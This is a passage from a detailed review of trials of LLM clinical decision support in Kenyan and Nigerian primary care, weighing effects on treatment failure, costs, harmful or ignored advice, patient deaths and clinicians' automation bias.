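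The difference may also be due to chance. The researchers made nine comparisons for these conditions without correcting for their number, which gives about a 37% chance of at least one false positive if the comparisons are independent. Whatever the cause, officers tested few of the at-risk patients, 5.1% in the tool group and 5.8% in the control group.

Patients were equally satisfied with and without the tool. Among 826 who answered a survey on the day of their visit, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation was about the right length. Patients could not see the tool, and although they had learned when they gave consent that officers might use AI, they did not know whether theirs did. The survey shows that the alerts did not visibly disrupt visits, but it did not measure how patients would feel if they knew an LLM was checking their clinician's work.

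### Four cents of computing and fifteen cents of antibiotics

Running the LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Antibiotic spending averaged $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, and the adjusted difference was $0.15 (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25). Agweyu and colleagues therefore write that the savings exceeded the cost of running the LLM. At these averages, treating 1,000 patients would cost $150 less in antibiotics and $40 more in computing, a net saving of $110. At the lower end of the interval, the savings would only equal the cost of running the LLM.

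The $0.04 covers only the LLM's tokens. It leaves out the cost of connecting the LLM to the medical record, maintaining the software, training staff and reviewing alerts. Penda and its software supplier quote outside researchers $700 to set up a demonstration version and up to $500 a month to host it, which gives some idea of the missing costs. At a net saving of $0.11 per patient, a clinic would need about 4,500 patients a month to cover $500. Penda, with more than 1,000 visits a day, could cover such a bill from its savings, but a single rural clinic with 50 patients a day could not. Agweyu and colleagues accept that the cost result may change once they count the total cost of owning the system.

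The saving is also uncertain. The researchers decided to analyze drug spending only after the trial, and they compared several categories of medicine without correcting for multiple comparisons. They found little difference in the other categories. They do not show that the total cost of a visit, including tests and later treatment, fell.

The reason antibiotic spending fell is also unclear. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the savings to "reduced antibiotic prescribing" in one passage but suggest in another that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The second explanation fits better with the nearly unchanged prescribing rate among feverish patients, although that analysis covered only a minority of the trial's patients. The University of Birmingham presents it as a finding that officers chose cheaper antibiotics.

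The organization that pays for the LLM may not receive the savings on medicines. Penda pays for the LLM, while patients or their insurers pay for medicines. Penda's clinics also have their own pharmacies, so cheaper prescriptions could reduce its income. A public clinic that buys its own drugs and gives them out free would both pay for the LLM and keep the savings.

### Why better notes did not become better health

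Agweyu and colleagues offer several reasons why the trial found no clear benefit for patients. Some of them hold up better than others.

One possible explanation for the small effect is that treatment rarely fails in primary care. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many patients have illnesses that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning by clinicians may change outcomes only slightly. This is convincing, since about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure. It also fits the first study, where the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits by the doctors' strict standard, whereas the trial's adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000. Most prescribing errors, such as an unneeded cough syrup, do not send anyone back to a clinic within two weeks.

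The researchers also write that failures were less common than they had anticipated, but their plan assumed that treatment would fail in 2% of control patients, and it failed in 2.0%. The trial lacked precision mainly because they had designed it to detect a halving of failures. Detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

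Another reason they give is that health depends on more than the visit, such as whether patients can afford the medicine and take it as prescribed. That must be true to some degree, but the researchers did not measure it, so the trial cannot show how much of the tool's benefit was lost after patients left the clinic.

A better-supported explanation is that officers were free to ignore the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, they fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of cases. In the first study, treatment errors fell more after Penda had coached clinicians to respond to alerts, though the tool had also improved by then. The trial did not add such coaching. The tool might have done more for patients if officers had followed more of its advice, but a clinic that buys it should expect the ordinary level of use.

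Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could have learned from each other, which would shrink the difference between the groups. There is little direct evidence that this happened. A configuration error briefly let some control officers use the tool, but it affected only 45 visits, and an analysis that dropped 33 control patients gave the same odds ratio. The quality of the notes also differed clearly between the groups, which shows that they did not become alike.

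Contamination is more likely to have occurred before the trial began. Just over half of the clinicians in the first study had used AI Consult until April 18, four days before enrollment started. If the trial's statistician assigned officers without regard to their group in the first study, many in the control group would already have used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts on the first check over time, so the control officers may have kept some of what they learned. The researchers do not list this among the trial's limitations.

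Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's care was already good, with regular audits and feedback, which left little to improve. Their colleagues' earlier results make this doubtful, because doctors had found errors in about 35% of diagnoses and 57% of treatment plans made without the tool at Penda's clinics. Decisions could have improved a lot, even if treatment failures could not have fallen much. The tool might help more in clinics with fewer resources, as Agweyu and colleagues expect, but many such clinics have no electronic record for it to check, and some lack the tests and medicines it would recommend.

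Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short to detect some benefits. A clinician told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she saw after the trial. The tool prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Had she missed it, the boy might have seemed well two weeks later, and a trial like this one would have counted his treatment as a success. Longer follow-up might reveal benefits in cases like his. The trial gives little reason to expect them for high blood pressure or diabetes, which do most of their damage over years when untreated, because officers who used the tool did not diagnose or treat more patients with these conditions.

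GPT-4o is now an old model. A newer one would probably give better advice, and might catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green in the first study. (The researchers date their version to May 2025, after enrollment had begun, so either the date is wrong or Penda changed versions during the trial.) But a better model would not by itself persuade officers to act on the alerts, or help patients who were going to recover anyway.

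## Safety of AI Consult: unsafe advice, ignored alerts and deaths

The randomized trial found no clear effect on how often treatment failed, but AI Consult could still harm some patients without changing that average. Clinicians may follow bad advice, for example by adding an unnecessary antibiotic, which creates a risk that would not exist without the tool. They may also ignore good advice and miss a chance to protect the patient, though this usually leaves the patient no worse off than in a clinic without the tool.

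If Penda presses its clinicians to follow more alerts, fewer patients will miss out on good advice, but more will receive care based on bad advice. Whether patients benefit overall depends on how often the advice is bad and how well clinicians recognize it.

### Harmful advice from the first version

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied the first LLM version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. They randomly sampled visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the fullest type of reply. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits, comparing the clinician's notes from before the click, GPT-4o's first reply and the final notes. They attributed a change to the tool only if it matched something in the reply and differed from the earlier notes.

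The doctors had safety concerns about 547 of the notes (37%) as written before the tool commented, and in 137 they thought the possible harm severe or life-threatening. About half of the concerns involved an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians might have corrected some of these problems without the tool, since they had not finished writing when they clicked for its comments.

In 115 visits (7.8%), GPT-4o's reply contained a recommendation that the doctors considered harmful. They rated the concern as major in 37 visits and minor in 78. The reply recommended an inappropriate medicine in 54 visits, left out a critical possible diagnosis in 37, and suggested a wrong diagnosis in 17. It recommended an unsafe dose in 6 visits and an inappropriate test in 3.

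Hallucinations appeared in 50 replies (3.4%), some of them because GPT-4o misread the clinics' shorthand. It took "FGC", which the clinicians use for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In eight replies it misinterpreted a measurement, for example by treating an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. Eight others contradicted the notes. One stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the clinician had recorded nothing about it. Such an error is more dangerous than a misread abbreviation, because a clinician may believe that someone has checked for those signs.

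The doctors rated 1,455 replies as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines and only 14 as falling short, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies must have been among the 1,455. A reply could be mostly in line with the guidelines and still recommend the wrong drug.

Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 visits and partly adopted it in 42. The tool's advice also led clinicians to remove a risk completely in 67 visits and partly in 51. (The article's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, and *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on the safety of healthcare AI, repeats the mistake.) In every 1,000 visits, about 80 patients got a safer plan and 46 got one that included harmful advice. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the net benefit, because a single dangerous drug can outweigh many small corrections. In another 362 visits,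 clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan even though GPT-4o had given helpful advice.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice (58%) than beneficial advice (22%). These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 22% appears to be the 118 visits as a share of all visits with a safety concern in the notes, including some in which GPT-4o gave no helpful advice. Excluding those raises the figure to about 25%.

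A bigger problem is that the doctors counted helpful advice as followed only if the clinician changed the plan, but could count harmful advice as followed when the clinician changed nothing. The researchers later audited the 37 major cases and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. The error would then appear in the final notes whether or not the clinician had read the reply. The audit also showed that the count depended heavily on individual judgement, since one reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37 cases.

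Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients who had received harmful advice and found no resulting injuries. The team could have missed patients who got worse and sought care elsewhere.

The researchers suspect that clinicians ignored good advice partly because they had lost confidence in a tool that sometimes recommended tests or drugs their clinics did not have. They write that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan primary care. Yet the doctors marked only 3 of the 115 harmful replies as unsuited to the patient's context, so poor local fit explains few of the harmful errors, unless the doctors counted unavailable drugs as inappropriate medicines.

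### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The automatic version of AI Consult has more detailed local instructions than the first version. In the randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The physicians rated the advice, recorded whether the officer had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified.

| Physicians' rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
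|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

In visits that set off a red alert, the advice was safe in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4.0%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe in 4.2%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%.

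Officers acted at least partly on unsafe advice for 25 of the 1,000, and fully followed advice in the worst category for three. In the first study, about 35% of visits to clinicians with the tool eventually began with a red alert at some stage. At these rates, an officer would act on an unsafe red alert in roughly 9 of every 1,000 visits.

Many more patients missed out on safe advice, which officers rejected entirely for 206 patients and followed only in part for 532. In the first study, coaching had made clinicians more likely to respond to red alerts, but the trial added no coaching.

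Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts (17 of 42) and 22% of the safe ones (206 of 918). This contradicts the idea that clinicians are especially drawn to harmful advice, although 42 unsafe alerts are too few for a precise comparison. Officers still at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe advice, about the same share as clinicians had adopted from the first version of the tool, so leaving the final decision to a human was a weak safeguard.

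The physicians judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. In most of these cases the officer had followed at least some of the advice. Officers had partly followed it in 487 cases, fully followed it in 15 and rejected it in 214. An officer who partly followed the advice might, for example, have added a missing diagnosis but still prescribed an unneeded antibiotic.

The physicians' verdicts on the officers closely match their ratings of the advice. They called full compliance justified in 180 cases, the same number in which officers had fully followed safe advice. They called rejection justified in 18 cases, and 17 of the rejected alerts were unsafe. So they almost never thought an officer had a good reason to reject advice they considered safe. But the officers had the patients in front of them and may have known that a patient could not afford a test or had already tried a drug.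 The 71.6% probably overstates how often officers made bad decisions, and it does not measure injury, since treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients.

The review covered only red alerts, so it excluded yellow alerts such as the one that revealed the infant's heart defect NPR describes. Because it examined only alerts, it also could not find visits in which the tool should have warned the officer but did not.

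### Two deaths during the first study

Two patients died during Penda's first study of the automatic version. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a doctoral researcher who wrote about the study for the website iAfrica, describes both deaths as potentially preventable "if AI alerts had been followed". This implies that two clinicians saw warnings and dismissed them, which differs from the account by Korom and colleagues.

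One patient who died, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The software, running silently, logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The death is some evidence of what the tool might have prevented, but not of clinicians ignoring its alerts.

The other patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation, saw a clinician who had the tool. It generated several red alerts that recommended reassessing the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. The death came early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the alerts or never saw them. If they never appeared, the software was at fault, and coaching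 the clinician would not have helped.

It is also uncertain whether either patient would have survived if the clinician had acted on the alerts. The reviewers knew that both had died, and warnings look clearer in hindsight. Red alerts were also common in the first weeks, so a clinician would have seen these warnings among many less urgent ones. But in both cases the advice addressed the dangerous symptom, which makes the warnings more convincing than the red color alone would.

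Both deaths were among 12 patient safety reports, which any Penda employee can file about harm or a near miss. Seven reports concerned patients whose clinician had the tool, and five concerned patients in the other group. In three reports from each group, including the deaths, the alerts might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In the group without the tool, these three cases were a death, a failure to investigate anemia and an unsafe prescription for a newborn.

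In three further reports from the group with the tool, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. These reports involved a misdiagnosis related to peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The tool did not create these errors, but a clinician who relies on it may take the lack of a warning as approval. In the last three reports, one from the group with the tool and two from the group without it, the clinician had not recorded the necessary facts or the patient had left before care was complete.

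Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of these cases. OpenAI repeats this in its announcement, giving the numbers of reports but not mentioning that two of the patients died. The conclusion fits the 12 reports, but they are a poor way to look for harm. There were about 3 reports for every 10,000 visits, while the doctors who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in about half of visits. Staff file a report when they notice harm and connect it to the care at Penda, and few would connect a drug's side effect to an alert that a clinician saw a week earlier. Penda's clinical quality team, which reviews all such reports, also helped develop the tool.

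### How much harm the randomized trial could have missed

The randomized trial monitored patients more closely. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths). A study physician reviewed each event with the lead investigator before the expert panel made the final decision about its cause. The panel attributed none to the tool. An independent safety board also reviewed the data during the trial and could recommend stopping it.

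The researchers write in the abstract that "LLM assistance was safe". They are more cautious in the discussion, where they write that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference between the groups does not show they were equally safe.

Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its group, its true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when no cases occur among *n* patients. At a true rate of 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, or about 5%.

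At 400,000 visits a year, a rate of 6 in 10,000 would mean about 250 seriously harmed patients a year, or about 160 if we count only the roughly 64% of Penda's visits that resemble those in its first study. These figures are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But the trial would probably have missed a rate of 1 in 10,000, or 40 patients a year, because the chance of seeing no case among 4,693 patients would be 63%.

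Penda found no injuries among the 67 patients whose clinicians had adopted harmful advice from the first version of the tool. By the same rule, the true injury rate could be as high as 1 in 22 because there were so few patients.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that clustering by officer would reduce the effective sample size by a third. On that assumption, the 4,693 patients count as about 3,100, and the ceiling rises to about 10 in 10,000, or 380 patients a year. It would rise further if most of the harm came from a few officers who accept whatever the tool suggests. The tool group had only 52 officers, so by the same rule about 6% of all officers could do this without any of them being among those 52.

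The ceiling is also valid only if zero is the right count, and that count depends on the panel's judgement of what caused each event. Suppose the tool shows a green check mark for a wrong diagnosis and the patient enters the hospital a week later. The illness would look like the cause, and the panel would need to see what the tool had displayed to recognize its contribution. The physicians did not see the tool's advice when they classified treatment failures, and the researchers do not state whether the panel saw it when judging the serious events.

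Comparing the two groups doesn't require anyone to judge whether the tool caused an event. Fourteen patients with the tool (0.30%) and 17 without it (0.37%) died or went to the hospital, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.94). The odds of a serious event could therefore be 70% lower with the tool or nearly twice as high. The upper end would mean about 34 extra events per 10,000 patients, more than five times the upper limit based on attributed events, which is lower only because it relies on the panel's judgement.

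The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care or immediate referral, for whom the quality of an alert matters most. It might therefore not have enrolled an infant as ill as the one who died in the first study.

After the safety board's first meeting, the team considered extending the trial to measure serious events, but decided against it because of the cost and effort of enrolling more than 100,000 patients. In their safety study, Agweyu and colleagues recommend monitoring the tool in routine use instead, as regulators do with new drugs, but they doubt that developers and clinics will accept the extra work unless a regulator requires it. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, determined that AI Consult fell outside its oversight.

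## Second opinions for health workers in Kano, Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of LLM advice with 21 community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma, in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. Physicians examined every patient themselves before judging how the advice had affected the care plan, whereas the Kenyan researchers judged AI Consult from clinicians' notes and patients' later health. The workers in Kano liked the advice and changed many of their plans because of it. Academic physicians who read some of the notes thought the plans had improved, but the physicians who had seen the patients found almost no difference.

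### Two plans for every patient

The study ran from January 30 to May 26, 2025, in two private clinics that belong to EHA Clinics. Health workers normally see patients at one clinic, and physicians see them at the other. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the study, and one of the researchers, Nirmal Ravi, is from EHA Clinics.

A health worker first questioned and examined the patient, then entered a plan in the electronic record with a diagnosis, any tests, and the treatment for each possible test result. The software sent this note to the LLM, and the worker could revise the plan after reading the reply. The researchers therefore had an "unassisted" and an "assisted" plan for the same patient.

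A physician then saw the patient independently, made a separate plan and provided the treatment. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's two plans, which the software labeled A and B, without being told which one followed the LLM's advice.

The trial's registration, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. The model was prompted to act as a supervising physician and to start with two or three short pieces of advice. The prompt listed the clinic's tests, ruled out scans, and noted that patients rarely return, so the worker should aim to treat them the same day. The model was to suggest a malaria test only when nothing else explained a fever, and to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease.

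For ethical reasons, the workers did not prescribe anything, order tests or discuss a diagnosis with the patient, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also prevented the study from measuring patient outcomes. The workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also faced no patients demanding antibiotics and had no reason to sell medicines for the clinic.

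Comparing two plans for one patient removes the differences between patients and clinics that complicated the Kenyan trial. But no worker reconsidered a plan without the LLM, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering the plan. Some workers may also have put less effort into their first plan because they knew they could revise it.

Many of the patients were sicker than those these workers usually treat alone. Outside the study, the workers would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. Abaluck and colleagues write that EHA's clinics have more staff than typical public clinics, which probably affected which patients came. They add that health workers in understaffed public clinics may also treat patients this sick.

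### Why the order of the plans mattered

The researchers enrolled 660 patients, but a software error spoiled the first weeks of physicians' ratings. Instead of randomizing which plan the physician read first, the software always showed the unassisted plan first until February 25.

Physicians were harsher on whichever plan they read first. In the correctly randomized period, they found an error in the first plan about 2.7 percentage points more often than in the second, and they were 7.2 points less likely to judge the first plan the less harmful of the two. If the unassisted plan had always come first, the LLM would have looked more useful than it was. The fall in the share of plans with errors would have looked like 3.6 points (0.9 + 2.7) instead of the true 0.9, and the assisted plans' advantage on harm would have looked like 10 points (2.8 + 7.2) instead of 2.8.

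A fixed order would also have let physicians learn which plan had followed the advice. The researchers therefore discarded the ratings for the first 169 patients and kept those for the other 491, about 450 of whom appear in most of the published results. They used all 660 patients for comparisons that do not depend on a physician's opinion.

Even with the plans in random order, physicians who guessed which one was LLM-assisted were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance. They tended to favor the plan they believed the LLM had influenced. When the researchers adjusted for these guesses, the effect on errors shrank from 0.9 points to 0.4, so imperfect blinding is unlikely to have hidden a benefit.

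### What the workers thought

After reading the LLM's reply, workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. In 95% of cases they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care. All 19 workers who answered the relevant question in the final survey wanted to keep using it, and about 90% trusted its advice.

The health workers reported a medical error in only 0.5% of the LLM's replies, although 10 of 18 agreed in the final survey that it had made errors. They may have reported so few partly because the software required a written explanation for each one. A clinic that relied on such reports would learn little about the tool's mistakes.

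### What the treating physicians found

The treating physicians found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points after the LLM's advice, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large improvement is unlikely. At Penda, where doctors reviewed charts using a different definition of error, the share of visits with treatment errors was about 7 points lower with AI Consult.

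In the Kano study, physicians compared each plan with the treatment they thought right for their own diagnosis, and counted even minor omissions, such as not advising rest, as errors. They thought about 9% of the plans written without assistance carried a risk of permanent harm or death.

The most common faults were omissions. Among the unassisted plans, 43% missed a diagnosis, 38% missed a medicine and 41% missed instructions for the patient. The advice reduced the share of plans missing a medicine by 2.5 percentage points and the share missing instructions by 2.2 points. Both reductions were statistically significant but small. The advice had no effect on diagnoses or unnecessary medicines, and with it, workers ordered slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

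For half of the patients, the physicians thought that the two plans would do equal harm. They also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan compared with the physicians' own plan. On their scale, an unneeded antibiotic for an adult's cold counted as a loss of 2.5 hours, untreated malaria as 9 weeks, and the wrong antibiotics for septic shock as 23 years. Under the unassisted plans, patients would lose an estimated 42 days on average. The LLM's advice reduced this loss by about 6 days, but the uncertainty ranges from a gain of 35 days to a loss of 23, because a few very dangerous plans have a large effect on the average.

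Before the trial, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) filed an analysis plan with four main measures: any treatment error, severe errors, which plan was better, and whether treatment matched the laboratory results. None improved clearly. The most favorable result was a drop of about one point in severe errors, which was borderline and could be due to chance. If the drop is real, the LLM's advice may mainly help the few patients whom a worker is about to treat dangerously.

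### Two verdicts on the same 59 patients

The researchers also asked three academic physicians in Kano, each with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, to review the plans for 59 patients. Two of them rated each case. They never met the patients, but they had the treating physician's notes and all the test results.

Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The 59 are therefore unusually difficult cases, and their results do not apply to all the patients. They do allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of reviewer:

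| | Academic physicians | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change with the LLM's advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Unassisted plans with a risk of long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change with the LLM's advice | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Lead of the assisted plan in being judged less harmful | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All the academic physicians' changes in this table were statistically significant, and none of the treating physicians' were. The two groups also disagreed about individual plans, and they agreed on whether a plan would cause short-term harm barely more often than chance.

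The academic physicians found a fall in errors 12 points larger than the other group did, but with only 59 patients, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 25 points. The two groups' estimates of long-term harm were close.

Abaluck and colleagues concluded from reading the cases that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure drove much of the disagreement. In one example they published, the patient had a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, and the worker had prescribed naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. The LLM advised the worker to measure the pressure again, start or adjust treatment if it stayed high, and reconsider the naproxen. The academic physicians gave the tool credit for such advice, even though the researchers' prompt had instructed it to leave high blood pressure alone in most patients.

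The researchers offer two explanations. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the danger of untreated high blood pressure. Alternatively, the treating physicians may have learned something from meeting the patients that made them doubt the extra treatment would work. They may also have thought the treatment would not help with the problem that brought the patient in, or that the patient did not care about it.

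Both explanations are plausible. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms until it leads to a stroke or heart attack, so a physician focused on a sore leg could easily undervalue treating it. But treatment usually has to continue for years, and patients at these clinics rarely return. A single month of medication does little good, but someone who reads only the notes may assume the patient will continue. To decide between them, researchers would need to follow patients with high blood pressure and see who stayed on treatment.

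The academic physicians had read the treating physicians' notes, so missing paperwork cannot fully explain the disagreement. If the treating physicians knew more, they must not have written it down.

A further check used GPT-5 instead of the treating physicians to judge harm. Its ratings were much harsher, with 96% of unassisted plans rated as risking short-term harm. They also improved only slightly after the LLM's advice, by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

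### What the laboratory tests showed

Physicians can be wrong too, so the researchers also compared the plans with laboratory results for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia. After the physician had finished, research staff offered a malaria test to anyone who reported a fever in the past day. Among patients with relevant symptoms, they offered urinary infection tests to women and girls aged seven or older, and anemia tests to adults. The researchers counted patients without symptoms as healthy unless a test the physician had ordered was positive.

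The results came back after the patient had left, so they could not influence the physician's own choice of tests. The table excludes patients whose test results are missing:

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 575 | 354 | 449 |
| Patients with the illness | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| **Ill patients for whom the plan included the test** | | | |
| Worker before the advice | 13 | 2 | 4 |
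| Worker after the advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| **Healthy patients for whom the plan included the test** | | | |
| Worker before the advice | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Worker after the advice | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

Workers wanted malaria tests for more than half of the patients, though the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare. With the LLM's advice, they dropped 30 of these tests overall: 22 for healthy patients, one for a patient with malaria and seven with no result. The workers still planned more than twice as many malaria tests as the physicians did.

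The worker removed the one positive test after misunderstanding the LLM's advice to make sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the plan would have provided the right treatment by luck. Since fewer than 3% of patients had malaria, the same mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary drug, which the advice was meant to prevent.

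For urinary infection and anemia, the LLM's advice encouraged more testing but did not pick out the patients who needed it. Workers added 15 urine tests and 27 anemia tests, and each set found only one more patient with the illness. Only 3.7% of the added anemia tests were positive, compared with 11% among all adults in the anemia analysis.

The extra tests may still have been worth the cost. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that a test costs about 50 cents, so the 42 added tests would cost $21, or about $10 for each illness found. They note that this excludes patients' time and the antibiotic resistance that can follow from more antibiotic use.

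The larger problem is that workers and physicians missed nearly all the anemia. Even after the advice, workers planned a test for only 5 of the 49 anemic patients, and physicians for only 4. The LLM was instructed to recommend a test for chronic fatigue, dizziness or shortness of breath, but it could do so only if the worker had recorded those symptoms.

These results also weaken the case for treating the physician's plan as the right answer. Physicians missed six of the 15 malaria cases, while the workers had missed two before they received any advice. The workers ordered 171 more tests for healthy patients, which at 50 cents each would cost about $86 for four more cases found. On the study's scale, an adult with untreated malaria loses 9 weeks of healthy life, so the workers' extra testing looks like good value, even in the dry season.

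The advice did not make treatment more accurate for any of the three illnesses. Before receiving it, workers planned the wrong treatment in 7.4% of the cases that the researchers could check, and the figure then fell by a negligible 0.4 percentage points. Most workers had written that they would treat only after a positive test, which left few errors to correct. Workers might be less strict with a patient who insisted on treatment.

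### Good and bad suggestions

The researchers had GPT-5 compare each of the LLM's suggestions with the treating physician's plan to find out why the advice helped so little. The LLM made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

Workers followed about a third of the suggestions. They had learned in training that the LLM could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. If they had recognized good advice, they would have followed far more of the suggestions that moved towards the physician's plan than of those that moved away. The rates below follow from the published averages:

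| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved towards the physician's plan | Followed when it moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Overall, the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the LLM's suggestions to follow. They showed some judgment about prescriptions and what to tell patients, but almost none about tests, where more than half of the LLM's suggestions moved away from the physician's plan. This fits the laboratory results, in which workers added many tests and found few illnesses.

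The health workers may have lost some of the benefit by being selective. Per patient, they followed 0.74 suggestions that moved their plan towards the physician's and 0.44 that moved it away, a net gain of 0.30. If they had followed every suggestion, those figures would have been 1.98 and 1.32, a net gain of 0.66. The larger gain does not make this safe, because the plan would contain three times as many bad suggestions.

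GPT-5's sorting may also have favored the LLM. In the researchers' direct comparison of the plans, assisted plans contained slightly more medicines that the physician had not prescribed and barely fewer omissions. A suggestion that differs from the physician's plan may still be good, as the missed malaria cases show.

The workers' notes may also have limited the LLM, which received only what they had written. To test this, the researchers combined the physician's record of symptoms and examination with the worker's diagnosis and plan, and gave the LLM these notes with the same prompt. The number of suggestions about tests that agreed with the physician rose by about a quarter, and the number that disagreed fell by about a seventh. The LLM's suggestions about medicines hardly changed. Even with the physician's observations, it made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away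 from the physician's.

Better notes would solve only a small part of the problem because the LLM's advice was also at fault. A newer model would probably do better than o1-mini, but the deleted malaria test shows that a worker can also misapply good advice.

In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. This is reasonable for the tool they tested, but broad for a study of two private clinics and a single model. In slides about the trial, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) point out that it took place outside the malaria season and that EHA's workers were better trained than average. Less trained workers might gain more from the LLM's advice, or be less able to tell when it is wrong. During the malaria season, advice to test less could also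 cause workers to miss many more cases.

### How well others filter advice

The Kano workers ignored two thirds of the LLM's suggestions and had difficulty knowing which to accept. In other settings, workers with little training may trust computers too much. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper about training India's ASHAs, describes a study from before LLMs in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible.

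Fully trained physicians judge advice better, but they still make many mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer written questions, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources. Physicians switched to the correct answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the LLM was right, and gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the LLM was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the LLM was right more often than wrong.

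The sources made wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the LLM's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged whether a source gave support, so they may have found it more convincing when they already doubted their own answer. Still, tools such as ASHABot that answer from approved documents may carry the same risk, because users may take a real document as proof of a wrong answer.

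Doctors trained to use LLMs can still be misled by the models' errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases with optional help from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the LLM's recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 14 points lower than the others after adjustment, and named the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91%.

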